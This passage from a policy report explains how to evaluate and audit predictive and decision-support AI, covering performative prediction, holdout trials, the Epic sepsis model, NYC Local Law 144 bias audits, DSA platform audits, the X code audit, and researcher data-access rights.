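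These theorems assume a single yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one, and the radiotherapy case is hypothetical. Simulations in the same paper also produced harmful models that looked good, even without assuming unusually strong treatment effects. How often this happens in real hospitals is unknown.

### Stable models and optimal ones

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the general mathematical statement. Let θ stand for a model's settings, such as the weights it puts on income and past debts. Let Z stand for a case, meaning its recorded features together with its outcome. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how wrong a model with settings θ is about case Z. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed population. Here they come from D(θ), the population that results when people act on the model with settings θ.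 The performative risk is the average loss on that population:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

E denotes the average. Because θ appears in both the loss and the population, changing the model changes both its predictions and the cases it predicts.

An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A stable model is the best model for the population its own use produces, so retraining it on new data from that population returns the same model. In symbols, θ* is stable if no other θ gives a lower average loss when Z is drawn from D(θ*).

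The two can differ, as a coin-tossing example in the same paper shows. The same arithmetic applies to lending.

Suppose that if the bank gave everyone a neutral forecast of 50%, 70% of applicants with poor credit records would default, and 30% of those with good records. Suppose also that the bank charges more to people it considers risky, so each percentage point a forecast is above or below 50% moves the true default rate a fifth of a point in the same direction. If a model predicts 70% for applicants with poor records, 74% of them will default. If it is retrained to predict 74%, the rate rises to 74.8%. After a few more rounds, the model settles at 75%, the stable point where forecast and outcome agree. The optimal model predicts 83% for the same group, although only about 77% default. This forecast is too high, but the model's average loss is lower because it pushes applicants towards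 extremes where they are easier to predict. Performative risk measures prediction error, so a model can do well on it while making some borrowers worse off.

Retraining is certain to converge on a single stable model if the loss is sufficiently well behaved and

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the population, the most that D(θ) can shift for each unit of change in the model's settings. The curvature γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upward as the settings move away from the best ones. The smoothness β is the most that the slope of the loss can change for each unit of change in the settings or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that number is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is always 0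 when the forecast is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, so the retrained model alternates forever between forecasting 0 and forecasting 1.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when people react weakly to the model and the loss function is strongly curved. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from optimal without such conditions.

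Convergence gives an institution little reassurance. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable model as one whose optimality cannot be refuted from the data it induces, so the institution's own records cannot show that the model is suboptimal. In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) also note that the framework cannot define the effect of deploying a model, because it leaves out the option of using none. To measure that effect, an institution needs cases that the system did not influence.

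### Ways of getting a comparison

The most direct method is a random holdout. The system scores every patient, but the hospital hides the scores for a few chosen at random and compares their outcomes with those of the rest. This shows both how accurate the forecasts are when nobody acts on them and whether acting on them helps. The method can require many patients. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 9%, each group needs roughly 13,500 people. Tests for bias need more because they divide the sample further.

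A hospital can also randomize caregivers, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend, by giving some of them access to the model and comparing their patients' average outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. This avoids the awkwardness of one doctor seeing the score for only some patients, but patients of the same doctor resemble one another, so the trial needs more patients. A before-and-after comparison is cheaper, but anything else that changed in the meantime can distort it.

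Staggered roll-out suits institutions that cannot train everyone at once. They randomly choose the order in which wards or offices receive the system, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Nobody loses a tool they already had. But the comparison ends once every ward or office has the system, and evaluating the next version of the software requires a new comparison.

Differences in leniency between staff can sometimes replace an experiment. Suppose a court's rota gives two judges similar defendants, and one releases 90 of every 100 while the other releases 70. The court knows how all 90 behaved. A researcher can set aside the 20 with the highest risk scores and compare the reoffending rate of the remaining 70 with that of the stricter judge's 70. If the rate is lower in the group selected by score, the score was probably a better guide to which additional defendants to detain than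 the stricter judge's own judgment. The method needs no new checks, but it fails if the rota sends harder cases to one judge. It also provides no information about the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the related point that cases on which people readily agree may never appear among the known outcomes.

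If none of these is possible, an analyst can try to correct the figures. Ansari and colleagues estimate how much the extra treatment prompted by a model has lowered the rate of bad outcomes, then add the prevented cases back. Suppose the 100 flagged patients were among 1,000 in the hospital, and the alarm prevented 60 cases, equal to 6% of all patients. Dividing 6% by the 10% of patients flagged gives 60 percentage points, and adding these to the apparent 20% restores the true 80%. The difficulty is in estimating the prevented cases. This requires a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, and no test can confirm that the analyst has allowed for everything that affects both treatment and outcome. So far the support for the method comes from simulations.

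### The objection to withholding a tool

Many clinicians dislike holdouts because they seem to deny patients something useful. Ansari and colleagues frame the objection in terms of the standard of care, saying that once staff have built a tool into their work, withholding it may endanger patients or unfairly reduce the attention they get. In the alarm example, hiding the result for 20 flagged patients would let about 16 deteriorate instead of 4.

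The main reply is that the hospital does not know its alarm is that good until it has made the comparison. If its model resembles the radiotherapy one, holdout patients are better off without it. They also continue to receive ordinary care, and the hospital can limit the risk by exempting patients with the highest scores and deciding in advance when to stop. A benefit as large as the one in the alarm example would become obvious after a few dozen patients. Small benefits take far longer to detect, but each holdout patient then gives up less.

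The case for withholding a tool from some patients to measure its effect is convincing when a hospital first introduces the tool, and weaker after years of use. By then, doctors may have stopped looking for the signs that the tool detects, so care without it may be worse than it was before the tool arrived. The holdout would then expose patients to a risk that the tool created. It would also measure the harm of taking the tool away from doctors who rely on it, which may be much larger than the benefit of introducing it. One compromise is to compare the current version with its successor, so that every patient has some version of the tool. This shows which version is better, but not whether either is better than no tool.

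The ethics are different for a benefit score. When the office ignores flags at random, the flagged claimants escape a check and public funds bear the cost. The honest claimants it checks at random are the ones with a grievance, although a lottery at least spreads that burden evenly.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is hard to recognise early, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted a warning model from Epic Systems, a supplier of patient-record software. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Its AUC, a measure of how well it separated patients with sepsis from those without, was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it generated alerts for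 18% of all stays.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, much of the gap between Epic's figures and the Michigan team's came from the choice of outcome. Epic had dated sepsis onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict what clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and excluded scores produced after the clinician had acted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other hospitals' results for the same model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

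Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Their paper, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, better than the first version at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across the sites, so one hospital cannot safely copy another's. Epic told the researchers in 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

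Both measurement problems affect these newer results. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so it missed untreated cases. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order both, which would help the patient meet the definition and make the alert look correct. The researchers acknowledge this but note that the rate of recorded sepsis did not change when the new version arrived. That is reassuring about the switch between versions, but the first version had been sending alerts at all four sites, so those alerts may already have affected the earlier rate.

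The best way to find out how well the system worked would have been to run both versions silently and compare them. Wong and colleagues say that this was not feasible because the hospitals depended on the models for care.

### What hospitals check and what the law asks

Many hospitals have not tested their models even in the simpler way. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises a survey of 2,425 US hospitals, of which 65% used predictive models. Among these users, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own data, or about 40% of all hospitals surveyed, and 44% had evaluated a model for bias, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: Hospitals Need to Improve Accuracy, Bias Measurement in AI*. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than those that bought them, and 79% of users had models from their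 patient-records supplier. The answers date from 2023, and evaluation has since become more common. The survey does not show how hospitals allowed for the effects of treatment, so some of the 61% may have measured a misleading figure like the 20% in the alarm example.

Suppliers often plan little monitoring. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of software for heart ultrasound, cites a finding that only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had plans for monitoring after release. More plans would help only if they measured the right thing. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise guidance from the FDA and the European Medicines Agency for concentrating on predictive performance, because a model can predict well and still be harmful.

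The EU's AI Act divides monitoring of high-risk systems between providers and deployers. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor a system's operation according to the provider's instructions and inform the provider where relevant. Under Article 72, providers must have a documented plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's lifetime, so that they can check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Deployers may supply those data. Article 15 adds a duty to guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs, but only for systems that continue to learn after release.

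None of these articles expressly requires a holdout, a random check of unflagged cases or any other comparison with cases that the system did not influence. A provider could include one in its instructions, and a deployer would then have to take it into account. Without such a comparison, the benefits office could report every month that one flag in five was correct, but neither it nor its provider would know how many errors the score had missed.

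## Audits and what they can establish

Auditors use the word "audit" for checks that establish different things. An outside auditor could have a benefits office check a random sample of the claims its AI score never flagged, to estimate the errors missing from its monthly figures. An auditor hired only to confirm that the office has a monitoring plan would learn nothing about those errors.

What an audit can establish depends on who examines the system, what criterion they apply, how much access they have and who acts on the result. AI auditing has few settled conventions on any of these. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 works on auditing whole AI systems and found that almost two-thirds proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one.

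### Auditors and criteria

In an internal audit, the provider's or deployer's own staff examine the system. They can question the engineers and run tests before release, but they report to a board or senior manager, who decides whether to disclose the result outside the organisation. In a commissioned audit, the organisation chooses and pays an outside firm. The DSA and New York City's Local Law 144 both rely on this arrangement and describe it as independent. In a stricter sense, an audit is independent only if the audited party neither chooses nor pays the auditor, who might work for a regulator, a state audit office or a university.

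An audit law can specify a precise measure without requiring a good result. Local Law 144 requires auditors of hiring tools to report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. But *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing it. The DSA does require auditors to reach a verdict, but no benchmarks exist for duties as open as assessing and reducing risks to civic discourse.

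Some auditors check whether an organisation has the right policies, controls and records, while others give the system inputs and observe what it does. The first DSA audits followed ISAE 3000, an assurance standard with roots in financial auditing, whose methods include reading records, interviewing managers, watching a procedure and repeating it. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Checkbox* that these methods suit ledgers and approval rules, which stay the same until someone changes them. The methods suit a recommender system badly because it keeps retraining on new data.

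Paperwork can still reveal problems that test queries cannot. The city's own assessment of Avola, the Dutch welfare tool, found that nobody tracked its errors. Testing the software alone can also miss failures that arise around it, such as an outdated database or a caseworker with four minutes per file. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. Aircraft certification follows the principle that finding faults in the whole system requires testing the whole system. For decision support, such a test would have to include the people who use the output.

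### What each level of access allows

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that, besides being able to query a system, auditors need "white-box" access to its internals and "outside-the-box" access to information such as documentation and deployment details.

An auditor who can only query the tool can submit pairs of applications that differ in one detail, such as a name or a gap in employment, and see whether the ranking changes. This can prove that the tool treats people differently but can't explain why, and it covers only the differences the auditor thought to try.

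The same test becomes more sensitive if the auditor also sees the internal scores. Suppose the tool rejects anyone below 0.50, and changing a name lowers an applicant's score from 0.90 to 0.55. The applicant passes both times, so an auditor who sees only the outcomes would record no difference. An auditor who sees the scores would find the drop, but still wouldn't know its cause.

Access to the full code and weights (the numbers a model has learned) lets the auditor trace which inputs affect the score and search systematically for applications the tool handles badly. This answers most questions about the software if the tool is a short formula, but a language model has billions of weights, which nobody can read as rules. In either case, the auditor can't learn from the code how recruiters use the ranking.

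Documents and staff fill some of that gap. From them, an auditor can learn where the training data came from, which tests failed, why managers chose the cut-off and what applicants have complained about. But an auditor who has only documents depends on what the company wrote down and chose to hand over. The levels of access complement each other, and an auditor with one does not simply know more than an auditor with another.

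### The code audit of X

The social network X published much of its recommender's code in 2023 and updated it in September 2025. This gave outsiders an unusual chance to see how much they could learn from code without the company's help. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who audited the code of the 2025 release, report that an earlier review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that inspected source code directly.

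The release runs to about 615,000 lines, too many to read from beginning to end. Bekavac and Mayer therefore started at the finished timeline and worked backwards. For each component they first checked whether the live product reaches it at all, then followed every input upstream until it either ended inside the release or depended on something missing from it. They sorted components into four classes:

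- fully inspectable, with both the logic and its settings in the release;
- visible logic, but with settings that X fixes elsewhere;
- a visible call to an outside service or model, whose workings are missing;
- a name and nothing more.

For example, X's released code might score a reply by a paying user for someone who doesn't follow that user. The code first drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old, a rule anyone can read. An external model then predicts 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like or a repost, and the system adds up the predictions using weights. The release contains neither the model nor the real weights, and all 30 weights in the code default to zero. Finally, the code multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 56% of the score. X may use other values in production.

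Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where running code depends on something missing from the release. The missing items include the two ranking models, the production values of the 30 weights, the switches that turn components on, and the label definitions used by Grok, X's language model, which can tag posts as spam or low quality. An auditor can therefore see that paid verification is an input to the ranking model, but not whether it raises a post's score. In 2023 the code multiplied paying authors' scores by four for their followers and by two for everyone else, but that code no longer runs. Old code also contained 36 references to missing parameters that look like further gaps. If the researchers had not checked which code the live product still runs, they would have reported mechanisms that X had abandoned.

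Some of the gaps would be easy to close. Publishing the production settings would show which kinds of engagement X rewards and which components are on. A list of live pipelines would separate current code from unused code, and updating the public code whenever the production code changes would let auditors date their findings. An auditor would also need to score matched posts with and without verification to learn how much it counts. The gaps around Grok are harder to close. Its prompts and error rates would help, but Bekavac and Mayer note that a language model may label the same post differently on a second run, so auditors would need the stored labels too. No outsider can confirm that the published code is the code that runs. This audit also does not cover the rewritten version that X released in January 2026.

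### Behaving differently under test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the conditions of an emissions test and reduced pollution only then. A provider of decision-support software could cheat an audit in a similar way with less engineering. X's code, for example, takes many settings from a configuration system that can give different groups of users different values. Any company with such a system could give known auditors' accounts a milder feed than everyone else's. There is no evidence that X has done this, but an audit that relies on accounts the company can identify could not rule it out.

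A less blatant way to game an audit is to submit only the best of several attempts. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, tested AI scribes, which turn recorded medical consultations into notes, by sending suppliers the same two simulated recordings. The suppliers produced their notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) warns that a supplier could have run a recording several times or altered the notes. Suppose a scribe makes a serious error in 40% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. A supplier that ran it five times would have about a 99% chance of getting at least one note without a serious error, and could submit that note unedited. The auditor identified this risk but found no proof that any supplier had exploited it. All 20 approved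 suppliers submitted notes with inaccuracies, so any that chose their best attempt still submitted errors.

Employers can make a similar choice with data. Gerchick and colleagues cite a worry about "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors try several datasets or models and report the one with the most favorable ratio.

An auditor can make it harder for a company to manipulate an audit by testing without notice, using accounts that look ordinary, insisting on live demonstrations and committing to a dataset before seeing any results. Comparing the test results with logs of real decisions is probably even better, because the company cannot change how it treated past applicants. It could still alter the logs, but that is a riskier fraud than scheduling a demonstration for a favourable day.

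### How many people an audit needs

Even an honest audit of a biased tool can find nothing if too few people have passed through it. Suppose a hiring tool advances 20% of men and 16% of women, an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power), while accepting a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

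n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84) / (0.20 − 0.16)²

The first two numbers come from the normal curve and stand for the 5% and the 80%. The middle bracket measures how much the two rates vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference between them. The result is about 1,440 men and 1,440 women.

An employer with 200 applicants of each sex a year has far too few to detect the bias reliably. It would advance about 40 men and 32 women, and the 95% interval for the difference in selection rates would run from 3.5 percentage points in favour of women to 11.5 in favour of men. A significance test would detect the bias less than one time in five. The impact ratio would be no more reliable, since advancing one more woman would raise it from 0.8 to 0.825 and advancing one fewer would lower it to 0.775. False alarms would also be common. If the tool really advanced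 18% of both groups, one group's rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's by chance in about three audits out of ten.

This employer would need about seven years to collect enough data, and it would probably have changed the tool by then. The problem is worse for small minorities. If the group with the 16% rate made up 5% of applicants, the auditor would need about 700 of its members, which means about 14,000 applicants in all.

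A provider with hundreds of customers can pool their data to get a larger sample, but the pooled result can hide a problem at one employer. Say ten employers each have 200 applicants of each sex, and nine of them advance 20% of both. The tenth advances 20% of men and 10% of women, perhaps because it set a different cut-off. The pooled ratio of women's to men's advancement rates is 0.95, while the tenth employer's is 0.5. A small deployer that publishes a pooled audit has therefore learned something about the tool but very little about its own hiring. It would do better to combine the pooled result with a test that needs few applicants, such as submitting matched pairs of applications.

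### Local Law 144 in practice

New York City's law took effect in July 2023. Employers must repeat the bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), an early study, reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices. These figures do not prove that the rest broke the law, because each employer largely decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. An employer with no posted audit may have no tool, a tool outside the definition or a tool it is hiding.

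Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report had estimated that more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. The city kept no public collection of the audits, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

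Published audits can understate disparities because many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios exceeded 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues show that many of the audited tools could fall below that threshold if these applicants were counted. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, for a ratio of 0.9, and also 15 of 300 people who left the question blank. In the worst case, where all 300 were women, the true ratio would be 0.75. The true ratio is probably somewhere between 0.75 and 0.9, but the published figure doesn't show this uncertainty.

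The required measure can also miss disparities at the cutoff an employer uses. For tools that score applicants, auditors report how often each group scores above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, two groups can score above the median at the same rate but get interviews at very different rates.

Enforcement has been the weakest part of the scheme. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. According to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by the blog 100 Percent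 Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. The department flagged one problem among 32 companies it examined, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17 possible violations in the same group, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* notes that the department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations. DCI sells these bias audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement. More inspections would raise the number of published audits, but they would not fix missing data or the lack of a pass mark, which are faults in the rules.

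### The DSA's yearly audits

The DSA's audits cover far more duties, and the auditors are mostly large accountancy firms. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. Solarova and colleagues compared four of those reports on three duties that concern algorithms. EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were almost identical in method and conclusions, although the two services have different users and patterns of use. EY said it had confirmed that YouTube can tell minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy" but gave no accuracy figure. For Facebook and Instagram, it accepted the ages that users stated.

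KPMG was more candid about TikTok, writing that it could not obtain sufficient evidence on all the changes to the recommender systems and so could not determine whether users' choices had altered their recommendations properly throughout the period. TikTok received a negative conclusion on this point, while other platforms received positive ones on thinner evidence. If that pattern is general, it rewards auditors for not looking too closely at what they have failed to establish. The comparison is limited because Solarova and colleagues had only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests.

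One proposal is to audit platforms with simulated users. To check the ban on advertising to minors based on profiling, an auditor would create accounts with different ages and interests, let them browse, and compare the advertisements they receive. This tests what the platform does without relying on its own explanations, which can be wrong. An earlier study looked at certain TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything and found that TikTok explained 34% of the videos shown to them by saying the user had commented on similar ones.

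Most auditors checked procedure when they audited platforms' duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that where auditors asked for improvements, they mostly wanted clearer policies and better documentation. For example, platforms must assess risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact. Three auditors recommended clearer rules on when to do so, but did not say whether any particular launch should have triggered an assessment. Auditors gave no opinion on these duties for four platforms already under European Commission investigation, so the platforms under most suspicion got the least scrutiny from their auditors. They were following advice from an industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which recommends withholding an opinion in many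 such cases on the grounds that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored that advice. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender, moderation and advertising affected systemic risks, and was the only auditor to give negative opinions on those duties. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating.

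Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counts negative overall conclusions in every 2024 audit report except Wikipedia's, and for 19 of the 21 platforms that had published by the end of the second round. But KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) reports that only 11% of opinions were negative in the first year and 6% in the second. Both can be right if a single failed duty is enough to make a platform's overall result negative. A critic and a platform can therefore quote the same audits for opposite purposes. The fall to 6% is hard to interpret because platforms may have improved or auditors may have become more lenient, and KPMG is itself one of the auditors.

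Platforms had published many but not all of the third round's reports by 1 December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies now compare their protection of children with the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which gives auditors a firmer criterion than they had in the first round. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, and FTI rejected its argument that doing so would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy.

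### The Ontario Auditor General

A state audit office does not risk losing business when it criticizes the organizations it audits. Between January and November 2025, the Auditor General of Ontario examined the provincial government's use of AI, including how Supply Ontario had chosen 20 suppliers from which doctors could buy AI scribes. The office read the bids, the scoring rules and the comments of the medical professionals who had assessed the scribes' notes, but it did not test the scribes.

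According to those comments, nine of the 20 systems invented information, such as a referral that nobody discussed. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two recordings. Supply Ontario approved all 20 suppliers anyway, because its scoring gave 4% of the points to accuracy and 30% to a presence in Ontario. It set no minimum for accuracy, so a supplier could score zero on it and still pass. Eleven of the 20 had supplied no outside audit report or certificate on security.

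The office also examined face-recognition software for people registering for government services online. The supplier had tested it on 214 people and described that group as too small, but the ministry did not challenge the supplier's report. If a tenth of the 214 belonged to one ethnic group, the test included about 21 people from that group. Even if the software accepted all of them, its true rate of wrongful rejection for that group could be as high as 13%.

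None of these findings required access to code. The auditor could see documents that the agencies would otherwise have kept private, and had no reason to judge them leniently. Any institution about to depend on such a system could start by asking for the suppliers' own test results and the score each criterion carried.

### Who chooses the auditor

Critics say commissioned audits mainly certify compliance. An auditor that wants next year's contract has reason to be lenient, and X's change of auditor shows that a harsh one can expect to be replaced. According to the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, eight platforms all passed the DSA's rule on letting influencers declare advertising, although auditors disagreed about what the rule meant and tested compliance with uneven rigour.

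The record only partly supports this. Paid auditors have found breaches at nearly every platform, and FTI has twice found that Pornhub failed to meet its most contentious duty. Auditors seem willing to report that a platform broke a specific rule, but they are much less willing to judge whether it has dealt adequately with a risk to elections or public health. Clearer criteria would therefore help even if platforms kept paying their auditors.

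Accrediting auditors is a common proposal. In aviation, recognised standards and oversight bodies govern who may certify what and how. If an oversight body can withdraw licences, auditors risk losing their licence as well as their clients. But accreditation mainly addresses competence, whereas X's change of auditor raised a problem of incentives. An accreditor would also need to see how auditors reached their conclusions, and researchers have found it hard to tell from DSA reports what methods were used.

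A public register of audits would be cheap. It would preserve the results that New York employers overwrite and show which auditors never find fault. Outsiders noticed X's switch from FTI to BDO because the DSA requires platforms to publish their audit reports. But a register lists only those who file, so a regulator needs its own inspections to find employers who should have filed and didn't. The Comptroller's review shows that such inspections can be done very badly.

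State auditors avoid the conflict of interest, but their reach is limited. They typically examine public bodies, publish recommendations they cannot enforce, and may not return to a subject for years. They also depend, directly or through other bodies, on agencies to disclose their systems, and cannot examine a system that nobody has declared. A 2026 audit by the New York Comptroller criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools (City & State, 2026).

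Another remedy would be for a regulator to assign an auditor to each platform for a fixed number of years and bill the platform. Some EU audit rules already require companies to change auditors periodically, though the company still picks the next one. Assignment would remove the threat that X carried out. But it would give the regulator more work and would not create new expertise, since a handful of firms would still do most of the audits.

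Assigning auditors would also make it easier to follow up on earlier findings. Ontario's Auditor General plans to return after two years to check whether the ministry has made the changes it reports making since the audit. DSA audits take place every year, but the same auditor returns only if the platform rehires it.

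## Who has a right to see the data, the logs and the code

Ontario's Auditor General could examine the choice of AI scribes because the law gives that office access to government files. Most people with a reason to examine a system have weaker rights. A regulator can demand far more than a university researcher can, and the institution that relies on a system may have no legal right to inspect it.

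### Regulators

Article 74 of the AI Act gives the national authorities that supervise high-risk systems full access to a provider's technical documentation and to the data it used for training and testing, as far as their work requires it. An authority can see the source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and has exhausted the checks it can make with the data and documents or found those checks insufficient. Leaving the code until last is sensible for a language model but clumsy for a benefits score that consists of a short formula, which an official could read in an afternoon.

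Authorities can also ask for logs, the records a system makes automatically while it runs, such as when it scored a claim and which version it used. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events that help people spot risks and monitor performance, but not in enough detail to reconstruct every decision. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, but they and deployers must keep the logs they control for only six months, unless another law requires longer. If an office refuses a claim on 3 March and the claimant complains in October, the log may have been deleted in September. An authority could then find out how the provider designed the scoring system, but not how the system scored that claim.

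For large online services, the DSA gives similar powers to the European Commission and to the Digital Services Coordinator (the national authority that supervises the DSA) of the country where the service is established. Both can demand the data they need to check compliance and require a company to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its yearly worldwide turnover for giving it misleading answers. The company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts, but normally has to comply in the meantime.

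Companies also contest how regulators use information they already hold. X went to court to stop Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator and Digital Services Coordinator, from passing information in users' complaints to its own supervision unit. X argued that the regulator could not pass on information from closed or undecided complaints, or use those complaints for wider investigations. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026) reports that the High Court ruled for the regulator in October 2026, so the unit may keep complaints and search them for signs of future breaches.

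Regulators rarely make public what they see. The Commission presumes the evidence it collects under the DSA should stay confidential, as Fabbri (2026) explains in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. Outsiders who want to check a regulator's conclusions therefore need their own access to the evidence.

### Researchers and public data

Researchers have their clearest rights under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers very large platforms and search engines. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

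Article 40(12) covers data that a service already displays publicly, such as posts and the number of likes they receive. Researchers apply directly to the company, which must grant access "without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. They may request only the data they need to study systemic risks in the EU, which include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights or public health. Universities, charities and other non-profit bodies can qualify.

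A right to collect public data automatically matters because a researcher can study very little of it by hand. Someone who read a post every five seconds for eight hours a day would need about 174 days to read a million posts.

Researchers can complain to a coordinator or to the Commission if a company turns them down. The Commission does not rule on individual cases, but it uses complaints to decide whether a company is breaking the law systematically. The dispute with X shows how long that can take and how researchers can go to court instead.

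### The case against X

Twitter had given academics free access through an API, an interface that lets programs request data. It withdrew that access in 2023, the year it became X and the duty to share public data took effect. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, and attributed €40 million of it to restrictions on researchers. The rest was for the misleading blue check marks that X sold to subscribers and an advertisement archive that was hard to search.

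The Commission's reasons became public only because the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives obtained the decision. In January 2026 the committee released a partly redacted copy and presented it as proof of European censorship. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, point out that the researchers wanted data that X already sold to anyone who paid at least $5,000 a month.

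X approved no applications before 26 January 2024, five months after the duty began. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%. Fabbri gives the share rejected as 95.8%, but the two figures add up to 100.5%, so at least one is inexact. X told the Commission that three employees assessed requests, all part-time. It repeatedly left applicants waiting more than a month for an answer while giving them two weeks to answer its questions, and it often asked for more information on one point before rejecting the application on another. The Commission treated processing times over two months as undue delay, which gives researchers a rough deadline that the DSA does not contain.

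X had also added conditions that Article 40(12) does not contain. It turned down people who were not affiliated with an institution or who worked outside the EU, and it steered rejected applicants towards paid access. X also interpreted the permitted purpose of research too narrowly. Marsh and Seiling give the example of an American who studies election manipulation in several countries, some of them in the EU. X would have objected that this project was not "directly and exclusively" about risks in the EU, and that it examined how bad actors used X, not how X itself worked.

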